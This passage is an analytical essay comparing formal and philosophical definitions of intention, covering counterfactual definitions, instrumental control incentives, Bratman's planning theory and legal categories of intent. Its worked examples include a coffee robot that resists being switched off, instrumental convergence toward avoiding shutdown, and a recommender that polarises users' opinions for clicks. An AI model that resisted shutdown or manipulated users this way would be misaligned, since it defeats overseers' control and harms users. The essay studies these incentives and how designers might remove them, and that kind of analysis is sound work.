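The complaint about missing the agent's real reason is less secure than the one about influence, because it depends on treating watching asleep as a separate, better value. The original model has only two values, watching and not watching. If a sleeping user simply counts as watching, the 2018 definition correctly implies that the recommender intends the user to watch. The complaint about influence still holds, because the intention still covers the sleeping user. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner might reply that the recommender "hopes" the user will fall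 asleep, the word they prefer for unlikely successes, but changing the word would not add watching awake to what the recommender intends.

The 2018 definition has the same fault in the spy example, which involves no sleeping user. Suppose the spy settles on his policy before he learns where the mines are, and there is a 60 per cent chance that they are in the east. Sending every submarine east would have an expected value of 0.6 to him, and sending every submarine west 0.4. The definition then implies that he intends only that submarines go east, even when the mines are in the west and he is luring a submarine there. A definition that picks one best value can't describe somebody who wants different values in different settings.

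### The surgeon again

The surgeon's operation has a 30 per cent chance of success. In one setting it would cure the patient, and in the other the patient dies either way. If the cure were guaranteed in the first setting alone, not operating would be the better choice. Under the newer definition, the surgeon therefore intentionally causes the cure in that setting and does not intentionally cause the death in the other, which is surely right.

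But if the patient dies, the surgeon has not intentionally caused anything about the patient's fate in the setting he is actually in. To say that he was trying to cure the patient, we have to look at a setting that did not occur. Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets Ashton's requirement that intention should not depend on success, because it uses the agent's model and not reality. The definition does meet this requirement when the surgeon's intentions are taken across all settings, so anyone applying it to a failed attempt has to look at all of them.

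The version in which the operation has a 5 per cent chance of a complete cure, worth 100, and a 60 per cent chance of a ten-year remission, worth 90, raises a more serious problem. The 2018 definition implied that the surgeon intended only the cure. The 2024 definition makes the opposite mistake. Operating is worth 5 + 54 − 5 = 54. If we fix only the remission, not operating is also worth 54. The setting with the complete cure then belongs to no minimal set, so the surgeon does not intentionally cause a cure even if he achieves one. The cure adds no more to the operation's value than the 5 the surgeon loses by operating, and the definition can leave out a contribution that small.

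The answer also depends on how finely we divide the settings. Suppose we split the remission into sixty settings, each with a probability of 1 per cent, that differ only in a detail nobody cares about. Each contributes 0.9. Fixing the cure and 55 of these remissions makes not operating worth 5 + 49.5 = 54.5. Without the cure, or without any one of the 55, it would be worth less than 54. The cure now belongs to a minimal set, so the surgeon counts as intending it after all, although his beliefs and preferences haven't changed in any way that matters to him. Ward and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which comes from the same minimality requirement that correctly excludes the spy's lucky successes.

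### Intention implies causation

In all these examples, agents intentionally cause things only in settings where their choice makes a difference. Ward and colleagues generalize this with the theorem mentioned earlier. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's subjective model.

The proof depends on what would happen in the setting if the agent followed the alternative policy from condition 2. If the outcome were the same, fixing it in that setting would change nothing, so we could drop the setting and still satisfy condition 2, which condition 3 rules out. The outcome must therefore be different under the alternative policy, which makes the agent's decision a but-for cause. The decision is a single variable, so it has no irrelevant parts to remove.

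This argument holds when we fix only the outcome. If we also fix other variables, this may change the outcome the alternative would produce, and fixing the outcome can then matter even where the alternative would have produced it on its own. The proof does not cover this case. Ward and colleagues also state a corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under all its policies, but this fails in some cases of preemption.

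The theorem concerns the agent's own model, so an agent can satisfy the definition of "intentionally causes" without causing the outcome in reality. For example, a pedestrian might press a disconnected button at a crossing, believing that it works, just before the lights change on their own. In his model, pressing the button is an actual cause of the change, so he satisfies the definition. To say that he intentionally changed the lights, we would also have to check that his decision was a cause in a model of the real crossing.

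### When two routes are equally good

The 2018 definition compares Bob's action with the best alternative in the reference set. If that set includes using an equally good lighter, Bob does not intend to affect anything by using matches. The 2024 definition requires only that at least one alternative satisfy the test. Leaving the garage standing does, so Bob intentionally causes the payment even when the lighter is also in the set.

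This depends on how we read condition 3, which does not specify whether a smaller choice of variables and settings must fail for that same alternative or for all of them. If it had to fail for all of them, the problem of ties would return. The proof of the theorem uses the same alternative throughout, and Ward and colleagues also compare the agent's policy with a single alternative when they restate the 2018 definition in their appendix. So the natural reading is that each alternative gets its own test, and an agent intends whatever passes at least one of them.

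The recommender example also requires this reading, because matching the user's taste is exactly as good as showing addictive content. The table compares the definitions on this case and others already introduced.

| What the agent does | Reference set | Intended under the 2018 definition | Intended under the 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob uses matches | Using the lighter; leaving the garage standing | Nothing | The payment |
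| The recommender shows addictive content | Matching the user's taste; always showing comedy | Nothing | Watching, when the user prefers drama |
| Daniel funds the first program | Funding the second program; doing nothing | Schools | Schools and clinics |
| The driver takes the road to work | Staying at home; driving into a wall | Arriving | Arriving and avoiding injury |

The newer definition handles Daniel's case better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had to remove the second program from the reference set to get the result they wanted. The newer definition tests each alternative separately, so the second program can stay, because the comparison with doing nothing still shows that Daniel wanted the clinics. The newer definition also works better when people choose badly. If Bob had a better scheme available, worth 60 to him, and the reference set included it, he would intend nothing by the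 fire under the 2018 definition. Under the 2024 definition he would still intend to get the money, which seems right, since he burned down his garage to get it.

The driver example shows a drawback of the 2024 definition. Adding an alternative to the reference set can remove intentions under the 2018 definition, but under the 2024 definition it can only add them. When the set also included staying at home, the 2018 definition ignored the alternative of driving into the wall. The 2024 definition tests that alternative separately, so the driver counts as intending to avoid the injury, along with the results of every other disaster in the set. If a modeller included all available actions, the agent would count as having a very large number of intentions, most of which it never considered.

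A careful choice of reference set can avoid both problems, so neither is decisive. But using the best alternative seems to risk the worse error, because an irrelevant tie can make us miss an agent's main reason for acting. If we use any alternative, we find the main reason along with many others, and we can sort them out by checking which comparison produced each one.

Neither definition explains why the recommender shows addictive content when matching the user's taste would work just as well, which is what most people would ask. The recommender gains nothing by showing addictive content instead of matching the user's taste, so it has no reason for the choice and no intention that would explain it.

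### Doubts about applying the definition

Researchers do not yet seem close to agreeing on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists the work of Ward and colleagues as a way to model intentions as instrumental goals, but calls consensus an open problem. It also notes that the computer scientists Shoham and Leyton-Brown described the attempt to define intention formally as "the road to hell".

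The definition needs a subjective model, which some artificial agents may not have. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* discusses agents that learn which actions bring reward without learning a model of their environment. It considers another of Duff's definitions, under which somebody acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. A reward could serve as a desire, and training makes an action more likely if it tends to bring about what is rewarded. But the paper concedes that this may apply the idea of belief too broadly, since an agent without a model does not know whether the result is possible. The problem is worse for condition 2, which requires a model in which we can fix the outcome. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural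 version, which relies on how an agent's actions change and not on what it believes.

Other researchers avoid the notion of intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. The paper borrows this approach from researchers who study animal behaviour, who face a similar difficulty.

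Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, treat intentionality as a matter of degree. They propose scoring an AI system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and averaging the scores with equal weight. The average places the system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would need closer oversight. They say that nobody has validated the proposal yet. Averaging gives strange results, since a system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would score 3.2, enough for the second-highest level. The score also doesn't identify which outcomes an agent intends. If Bob scored highly, we would know that he pursues goals in an organised way, but not whether he burned his garage for the money or to destroy Alice's car.

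## Intended outcomes, instrumental goals and control incentives

People intend many things only as means to something else. When Bob wrongly believes that his insurer pays only for fires that spread, he wants Alice's car to burn so that he will be paid. A definition based on reasons counts such means as intended, because a reason to want the end is also a reason to bring about whatever the end requires. Ashton requires this of any definition of intent in algorithms and calls it means-end consistency. An agent that directly intends a result must also intend the steps necessary to reach it.

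### The coffee robot

Ward and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a robot that fetches coffee. It has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. They conclude that a successful robot intentionally causes each of these steps, because it could skip any step that would happen anyway.

Suppose the robot gains 10 units of utility from getting the coffee and loses 1 for each step it takes, and somebody will switch it off unless it resists. The full three-step plan has a utility of 10 − 3 = 7. If the robot leaves out any one step, it doesn't get the coffee, and its utility is −2. But if the result of that step were guaranteed, the robot would get the coffee in two steps, for a utility of 8. Each step therefore passes the counterfactual test.

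The result is the same if the only alternative is to do nothing. Guaranteeing the coffee makes doing nothing worth 10, so the coffee is a minimal set by itself. Guaranteeing the beans, the running machine and the robot staying on also produces the coffee, but guaranteeing only two of them doesn't, so these three form another minimal set. Neither set contains the other, so the definition allows both. The robot therefore intends the coffee as well as the means to it.

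Whether the robot intends to stay on depends on how likely somebody is to switch it off. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent, and the robot must decide in advance whether to give up 1 unit of utility to resist. The plan is worth 8 − 2 = 6 without resistance and 8 − 1 = 7 with it, so the robot resists. It then intentionally stays on in the setting where somebody tries to switch it off, but not in the setting where nobody does, because there it would have stayed on anyway. If the chance were below 10 per cent, the robot would lose more utility by resisting than it gained, so it wouldn't resist.

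### Many goals, the same means

The coffee robot illustrates an older argument about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, unless something counteracted the tendency. Nick Bostrom developed this argument as the instrumental convergence thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014). A robot that is off can't fetch coffee, mow a lawn or prove a theorem, so staying on is useful for all three goals, even if the robot doesn't value its own survival.

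An instrumental goal in this sense is an outcome that an agent pursues because it helps bring about another outcome. The older argument is about what agents with many different goals would tend to do, while Ward and colleagues' definition applies to one agent with one model and one policy. The two are compatible, but the argument doesn't show that a particular robot intends to stay on. The robot that faces a 5 per cent chance of being switched off has the usual reason to prefer staying on, but it does nothing to prevent the shutdown.

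### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formalised instrumental goals in *Agent Incentives* before Ward and colleagues turned to intention. Their definition replaced an earlier one based on whether an agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under the earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program has no way to make that happen. The newer definition is based only on the influence that the agent's decision really has.

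An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some decision d, and some observation o that the agent might make, such that:

EU(π\* | o, X as under d) ≠ EU(π\* | o)

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility when it follows its optimal policy after observing o. The left-hand side is its expected utility when it still follows that policy, but X takes the value that decision d would have given it. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

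*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that chooses posts to get clicks from a user. The posts attract clicks directly, but they can also change the user's opinions, which affects what they click on. Suppose, with invented figures, that balanced posts get 5 clicks and don't change the user's opinions. Polarising posts would get 4 clicks if the user's opinions stayed the same, but they polarise the user, who then clicks 8 times. The optimal policy is to show polarising posts. If we keep those posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after balanced posts, the clicks fall from 8 to 4. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

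*Agent Incentives* also describes how designers could remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the example, balanced posts would then earn 5 and polarising posts 4, so the system would show balanced posts and gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. The prediction has to concern the original user, because the incentive could return if the model learned from clicks by people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed.

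### The graphical condition

We can sometimes rule out an incentive without knowing any figures, by looking at the arrows in the causal diagram. An instrumental control incentive on X requires a directed path of this form:

decision → … → X → … → utility

X can also be the utility at the end of the path. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He cares about the grass and his sprinkler affects it, so he can have an incentive to control it. He would also like to control the weather, but no path leads to it from his sprinkler, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it.

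*Agent Incentives* proves that this condition is sound and complete. Soundness means that the diagram contains the path whenever the incentive exists. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so giving it the value it would have under another decision changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X can't affect utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal.

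Completeness means that for every diagram with such a path, at least one choice of equations and probabilities creates the incentive. To prove this, we can let each variable on the path copy the one before it, starting from a decision of 0 or 1 and ending with the utility, and make all the other variables irrelevant. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting X to the value it would have under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0, so the incentive exists.

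Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical condition. If an outcome doesn't depend on the decision, or utility doesn't depend on the outcome, guaranteeing the outcome can't improve any alternative, so the outcome isn't in any minimal set. To prove completeness, they use much the same copying model. An agent that chooses 1 gets a utility of 1, and choosing 0 would be just as good if X were guaranteed to be 1, so the agent intentionally causes X to be 1.

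They call this a key result and say it shows that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. The coffee robot seems to be better evidence for that claim, because the shared condition shows only that the two properties are possible in the same diagrams, and a particular model can have either one without the other.

### Where incentives and intentions come apart

Suppose Bob gets 100 from the insurance and loses 10 if Alice's car burns, because he would be sorry about it. For simplicity, the insurer always pays and the garage is worth nothing to him. Burning the garage is then worth 90 and leaving it alone is worth 0. The table shows what happens when we change one variable at a time.

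| Variable | Bob burns the garage, but the variable is as if he hadn't | Bob leaves the garage alone, but the variable is as if he had burned it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance payment | −10 | 100 |
| Alice's car | 100 | −10 |

The middle column shows the test for an incentive. Both figures differ from 90, so Bob has an instrumental control incentive on both variables. If he could control the car separately, he would save it and raise his utility from 90 to 100. The last column shows the test for intention, where only the figure for the payment reaches 90. If the car were certain to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would give Bob −10, so he would still light the fire. Bob therefore does not intend to destroy the car.

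The incentive test keeps the agent's policy and changes the outcome, while the intention test keeps the outcome and changes the policy. The incentive test also requires only that utility would be different, so a variable counts whether its present value helps or hurts the agent. Counting only variables whose present value helps would exclude the car, but it wouldn't be enough to identify what Bob intends. If he also enjoyed the warmth of the fire, worth 1 to him, the warmth would still count. He wouldn't intend it, though, since the payment alone would decide whether he lit the fire. *Agent Incentives* itself describes Kleiman-Weiner's notion of intention as "more refined".

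An incentive on a variable doesn't imply that the agent will try to control it, either. The coffee robot that faces a 5 per cent chance of being switched off does best by not resisting, which is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. If it didn't resist but still stayed on, as it would have by resisting, it would get 8. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on staying on, although its optimal policy is to let people switch it off.

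The other difference is that incentives concern optimal policies, and intentions concern the policy the agent actually chose. Suppose nobody wants to switch the robot off, and it could make equally good coffee with a kettle, which would reduce its utility by 1. Using the kettle gives a net utility of 9, and using the espresso machine, which also needs beans, gives 8. A badly trained robot uses the machine anyway. Compared with doing nothing, it intends to get the beans and run the machine, because if both were guaranteed to happen, it could do nothing and still get coffee, with no loss of utility. But it has no instrumental control incentive on the machine, because under the optimal policy the kettle has already made the coffee, and running the machine as well would not change utility.

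### What a designer can conclude from a diagram

If a correct diagram has no path from the decision through a variable to utility, a designer can rule out an instrumental control incentive on that variable, whatever the equations are. Ruling out intention in the same way requires a diagram of the agent's subjective model, which may contain arrows that the real world lacks. For example, when Bob misunderstood his insurance, his model had an arrow from Alice's car to the payment.

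The condition also assumes that there is a single decision and that nothing else adapts to it. Everitt and colleagues describe a learning system in which one part, the actor, chooses actions to earn good scores from another part, the critic. In their diagram, the actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path from the action to that score passes through the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, which depends on the state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

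If the path is present, a designer can conclude only that an incentive or an intention is possible. The diagram does not show whether either exists, how strong it is, or whether the agent would welcome or regret the outcome. Determining this requires the equations and probabilities and, for intention, also the agent's policy and the alternatives to it.

Removing a path doesn't necessarily protect the variable. If the user in the earlier example would have clicked on 6 polarising posts with their original opinions, the redesigned system would still choose those posts over balanced ones. It would continue to polarise the user as a side effect, despite having no incentive to do so. The same limit applies to the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al.), which trains agents to ignore any benefit that comes through a "delicate" part of the world, such as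 a user's opinions. These agents have no incentive to control the delicate part, but they may still disturb it.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that some instrumental goals can't be removed like software bugs because they follow necessarily from the ends designers impose, the time available and the constraints of the environment. This is plausible for a robot that needs to be on to fetch coffee, but it doesn't rule out the redesigned recommender, whose designers changed the end itself. The paper also argues that other instrumental goals arise by accident, when parts of a complex system interact with the environment in ways no designer fully anticipated. Those are harder for this kind of analysis to detect, because designers can't draw causal paths they haven't thought of.

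## The planning theory: intention as commitment to a plan

The definitions so far can explain why Bob burned his garage on Friday. They are less useful for explaining his intention on Monday, when he had decided to burn it but hadn't yet bought matches. Michael Bratman's planning theory, set out in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), holds that to understand what intentions are, we should look first at intentions for the future, like Bob's on Monday. This reverses Anscombe's approach, which took intentional action as the basic case.

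### What plans are for

Suppose Bob would be equally happy to burn the garage on Friday or Saturday, and on Monday he settles on Friday. His desires and his beliefs about what each night offers haven't changed, but he behaves differently. He works out where to get matches by Friday. He turns down a dinner invitation for Friday evening that he could have accepted on Sunday, before he decided. On Friday night he checks whether the fire has caught, and relights it if it goes out.

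Bob's behaviour illustrates the three roles of intentions in Bratman's theory. An intention leads the agent to consider how to achieve it, rule out incompatible plans, and track whether it is succeeding. Bratman (1987) developed the theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Bob's plan is partial because it settles when he will light the fire but not how, and he fills in the rest as he goes.

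Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs. He admits that his argument for this in the 1984 paper is only indirect. It rests on how much an account of intentions as parts of plans can explain.

Planning is useful whatever people want, because it lets them coordinate their actions over time and with each other. But a plan can do this only if the agent could carry it out in the world as he believes it to be. Bratman therefore requires a rational agent's intentions to be "strongly consistent", which means the agent could fulfil all of them together if his beliefs were true. Desires don't have to meet this standard. Somebody can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but he can't reasonably intend to do both.

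The three roles also help identify side effects. Bratman imagines running a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. He intends to get to the track by 9 a.m., so he thinks about how to get there. He does not think about how to wear down his sneakers, or adjust his running to make sure that it happens, so he does not intend it. The counterfactual test gives the same result, because he would still run if the sneakers were going to wear out anyway. Bratman adds that he may still wear them down intentionally, especially if they are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs. He thinks we call such results intentional partly because we hold people responsible for them, and that this should not affect what we say about their plans.

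### Goals that persist

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned much of this into a logic for artificial agents. In this logic, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. It chooses some of those worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. A persistent goal is something the agent believes is not yet true, wants to become true, and will not give up until it believes that it has succeeded or never can. A more flexible version also lets the agent drop the goal when it stops believing the reason for it.

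Intentions are persistent goals to have done something. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of doing it while believing that it is about to do it, so doing it by accident would not count. To intend a result, the agent must also have some plan for bringing it about. The three roles follow fairly naturally, because an agent that can't simply drop its goal has to look for means, avoid adopting conflicting goals, and try again after a failure.

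The conditions for dropping a goal resemble the counterfactual test, except that they apply when the agent actually learns something new. If Bob learns on Wednesday that he will get the money without a fire, he should call the fire off. A well-known puzzle in AI shows why the condition must be stated carefully. Dudley plans to rescue Nell, who is tied to a railway line. He is confident in his plan, so he believes that she will be safe, concludes that there is nothing left to do and stays at home. The counterfactual test avoids this mistake because it depends on whether Nell would be safe without Dudley's action. Cohen and Levesque avoid it by requiring Dudley to believe that Nell is already safe before he drops the goal as achieved.

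They use the same conditions to treat side effects. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt. He chooses only among worlds that fit his beliefs, so every world he chooses contains the pain, which makes the pain one of his goals in the weak sense. But it need not be a persistent goal. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the patient will happily stop expecting pain, without believing either that he has already had it or that he could never have it.

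This works for a patient who changes his mind about the pain. But if he believes to the end that the filling will hurt, the pain, like the filling, stays among his goals until he thinks it has happened, so it satisfies the definition of a persistent goal. To exclude it, we would have to ask what he would have done if he had learned of an anaesthetic, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the logic cannot express counterfactuals. The logic also does not represent the agent's utilities.

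Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), note that the logic also departs from Bratman by defining intentions in terms of sequences of beliefs and goals over time, whereas Bratman gives intentions a distinct role. Many later logics in this belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition treat intention as a basic notion and do not define it. Ward and colleagues give this as one reason for not using such logics to assess machine-learning systems, which do not come with their intentions specified.

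### The closure problem

Logicians still have trouble with side effects. The standard possible-worlds model of belief implies that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Applied to intention, the same method implies that an agent intends everything that follows from its intentions. Most logicians in the field reject this property, called closure under entailment, for intention.

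Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, give two explanations of why it fails. The first is ignorance, as when people intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine because they don't know that it comes from animal products. The second is that people can intend only what they believe they control. Only the second explains the case of the dentist's patient, because he knows that the filling will hurt.

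Beddor and Goldstein had already proposed a theory to deal with such cases. On their theory, every intention is an answer to the question of what to do. The theory divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each option the agent is considering, and the agent can intend only a cell or a combination of cells. Someone deciding how to get to a railway station might have one cell for the bus, one for the tram and one for walking. He can intend to take the bus, or to take either the bus or the tram. The patient has one cell for having the tooth filled and one for not having it filled. In some possible worlds the filling is painless, so "I will be in pain" does not match either cell or their combination, and he can't intend it.

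Khaitovich and Özgün object that this theory still cannot separate two propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds. If an agent intends one, it has to intend the other. They offer two counterexamples:

- A treatment reduces a patient's chance of losing his teeth from certainty to 50 per cent. He intends to have a 50 per cent chance of keeping them, but does not intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them.
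- A citizen pays her taxes to avoid punishment, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. She intends that her taxes are paid, but not that her paid taxes go on ceremonies.

In a second version of their theory, Beddor and Goldstein also consider what a sentence is about. This lets them distinguish some equivalent sentences, such as "I will take the bus" and "I will take the bus, and it will either rain or not". But the worlds in which a simple sentence is true still determine its topic, so two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same topic. Khaitovich and Özgün instead build a "hyperintensional" logic, which can distinguish propositions that are true in all the same worlds, by describing the agent's decision problem in terms of topics as well as worlds.

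Neither counterexample is conclusive. The tax example is more convincing about what someone intends, but it works only if we exclude every world where the monarch breaks with custom. If we include those worlds, the citizen can pay taxes without funding ceremonies, and Beddor and Goldstein get the right answer. The two descriptions of the patient's chances are equivalent, but he might well say that he intended to get his risk down to 50 per cent, which he supposedly didn't intend.

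A causal model handles the tax example without a special logic. One variable records whether the citizen pays, and another records whether the monarch has the citizen's money for ceremonies. The two always match, but we can still set the second independently of the first. If the monarch had the money anyway, the citizen would still be punished for not paying, so she would still pay. The ceremonies are therefore a side effect. This method can't separate the patient's two chances, because they are the same variable.

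Khaitovich and Özgün want to keep the principles that rational intentions should be consistent and that they should "agglomerate", meaning that someone who intends A and intends B also intends A and B together. They acknowledge that agglomeration is the more contentious principle. It is also the one that creates a problem for the counterfactual test.

### The video game

Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each he has to guide a missile to a target. Hitting either target earns a reward, but he knows he can't hit both, because the games are linked and shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The games are hard, so trying both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, in the way he was trying to.

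Bratman says that the player hit target 1 intentionally. But if the player intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard to hit each. He knew he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would have been inconsistent, making him irrational. Trying both games is reasonable, so he did not intend to hit either target. Bratman uses this argument to reject what he calls the Simple View, that to do something intentionally one must intend to do it.

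To apply the counterfactual test, suppose the player has a 0.3 chance of hitting each target, the prize is worth 10 and playing costs 1. His chance of a prize is 0.6, so playing both games is worth 6 − 1 = 5. The table gives the value of not playing when the targets keep the results they would have had if he had played.

| Results fixed as under playing | Not playing |
|---|---|
| Neither target | 0 |
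| Target 1 | 3 |
| Target 2 | 3 |
| Both targets | 6 |

Fixing one target leaves him with a reason to play, but fixing both removes it. The two targets therefore form a minimal set, and he intends to affect both. Adding the option of playing only one game, at the same cost, doesn't change this. If target 2 has the result it would have had anyway, playing only the first game is worth 5, the same as playing both. The same holds with the targets reversed.

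Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's further definition, of intending to bring about a particular value, leads to a contradiction. Suppose a second hit would add nothing to the prize. Playing is worth 9 with target 1 set to "hit" and 2 with it set to "missed", so the player intends to hit target 1. By the same calculation, he intends to hit target 2. He does not intend to hit both, because that can't happen, so his intentions do not agglomerate. If we consider the targets as a pair, the best possible results are hitting only target 1 and hitting only target 2, which are both worth 9. He therefore counts as intending each of these results, although each excludes the other.

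Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that he only hopes for each hit, as they say of the lottery ticket. If agents could intend only outcomes that were more likely than not, they could never intend two incompatible outcomes. But they could still intend three outcomes that can't all happen. Suppose exactly one of three machines will break down, each with equal probability. Each then has a 2/3 chance of working, so an agent could intend each to work while knowing that all three can't. Bratman makes much the same objection to requiring that an agent believe an intended outcome is more likely than not. He also thinks people can intend to do something without believing they will, such as stopping at the bookstore on the way home when they know they are absent-minded.

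Ward and colleagues' definition does better here. The player intentionally causes a hit on target 1 in the settings where his first shot would succeed, and a hit on target 2 in the settings where his second would. He does not intentionally cause both in any setting. This also fits Bratman's view that the player who hits target 1 does so intentionally. The definition does not fully answer Bratman, since the player doesn't know which setting he is in and is trying for both targets when he acts.

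A defender of the test could appeal to Anscombe's question. Asked why he is moving his left hand, the player would say "to hit target 1", and asked about his right hand, he would say "to hit target 2". Both answers are true and neither is confused. Bratman considers a similar objection, based on Anscombe's remark that trying to get something is the primitive sign of wanting it. He replies that intentions do more than guide present action. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to rule out plans that conflict with hitting it, including any plan to hit target 2, and he doesn't. He might instead intend to try for each target, or to hit one of the two, and he can hit target 1 intentionally while carrying out that intention.

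If we add a variable for winning the prize, the test also identifies the intention to hit one of the two targets. So the dispute is only about whether the agent also has a separate intention to hit each target. Consistency is a reasonable demand on plans, but it is less clear why it should apply to the purposes of a single act. People often pursue several goals that can't all be achieved, to improve their chances of achieving at least one.

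Bratman raises a harder problem for the test, although he wasn't writing about the test. He compares the two games with a person who has one gun and only enough skill to aim in the general direction of two neighbouring targets. If that person hits target 1, he has intentionally hit one of the two but has not intentionally hit target 1. If we give this case the same probabilities and utilities as the video game, the test gives the same result. For Bratman, the difference is that in the video game each target separately guides one of the player's hands, which the probabilities and utilities leave out.

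### Choosing a policy

Ward and colleagues say in their appendix that their definition captures commitment because it concerns the intention with which an agent chooses a whole policy, and this choice commits its future decisions. They are responding to Ashton's requirements for algorithms, one of which is that an agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions. A policy that includes the actions arguably meets this requirement.

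The definition does not capture commitment in Bratman's sense, which matters mainly when an agent could later reconsider a decision. The model contains only one decision, so Bob has no later opportunity to reconsider the policy he chose.

Suppose two versions of Bob have the same model and the same policy. The first decides to burn the garage on Friday and stops thinking about it. The second reconsiders every morning, reaches the same answer each time, and also burns the garage on Friday. Under the definition, both have the same intentions, but only the first has settled on a plan. If a friend invites them to dinner on Friday, the first Bob declines because he already has plans, while the second considers moving the fire to Saturday. We could add the invitation to the model and give them different policies, but this would record only what they do, not that the first Bob declines because he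 has already decided.

A policy is also complete, since it gives an action for everything the agent might observe. Plans in Bratman's sense are useful partly because they are incomplete and leave people with specific questions to answer later. An agent that could calculate everything in advance might need only a policy. Bratman's theory applies best to agents that can't, which include all humans and probably most machines.

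### Whether the theories compete

The counterfactual and planning accounts mostly describe different things. Ward and colleagues leave out intentions for the future, and Bratman's 1984 paper leaves out acting with a further intention. An agent can have either kind of intention without the other. On Monday Bob has a plan, but he hasn't yet done anything that could have a purpose. Conversely, Bratman wonders whether somebody who reaches up to catch an unexpected ball has any intention at all in his sense. By the counterfactual test she does have one, because she would have no need to catch the ball if it were going to miss her face anyway.

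The planning theory and Ward and colleagues' counterfactual definition conflict over means. Bratman knows that his jump shot in basketball includes stopping on his left foot, but says he may intend only to shoot, because his plans leave such details to his skill. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he intends the stop, just as the coffee robot intends each of its steps. We can't avoid this result by leaving the stop out of his subjective model, because he knows the shot requires it. Bratman's answer seems closer to how people think about what they are doing, but the counterfactual answer is more useful for finding out which steps an agent would skip if it could.

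Some philosophers reject the idea of a planning state. *Disjunctivism about Intending* describes Bratman's kind of view as overwhelmingly predominant in philosophy, then argues that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or trying and failing to do it, with no mental state common to both. If this is right, Bratman is wrong about what an intention is, but the counterfactual definitions could still hold because they do not rely on such a state.

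## The law's categories of intent and their formal counterparts

The counterfactual definitions and the planning theory both imply that Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car. A criminal court might still punish him for destroying it, because criminal law recognises several states of mind besides aiming at a result.

### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for American criminal statutes, which many states have adopted at least in part. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code urges legislatures to drop terms like "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning, and use only four, ranked here from most to least culpable. A person causes a result:

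- purposely, if causing it is his "conscious object";
- knowingly, if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it;
- recklessly, if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation;
- negligently, if he is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it.

Bob could destroy the car in any of these ways. He does it purposely if he thinks his insurer pays only for fires that spread, and knowingly if he expects no such benefit but is practically certain the car will burn. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the fire will spread and lights it anyway, he is reckless. If he never noticed the car parked against the garage, he is probably negligent.

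### Oblique intent in English law

English judges have avoided defining intention, and Lord Bridge advised trial judges to leave its meaning to the jury's good sense. Judges have had to say more about oblique intent, and the leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). According to E-Law Resources' *R v Woollin*, Woollin threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the child died of a fractured skull. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Woollin of murder if he must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him.

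The House of Lords held that the judge had misdirected the jury. According to Legum's *R v. Woollin*, Lord Steyn said that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. The judge should have told the jury that it could not infer intention unless it was sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to follow, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that Woollin appreciated this.

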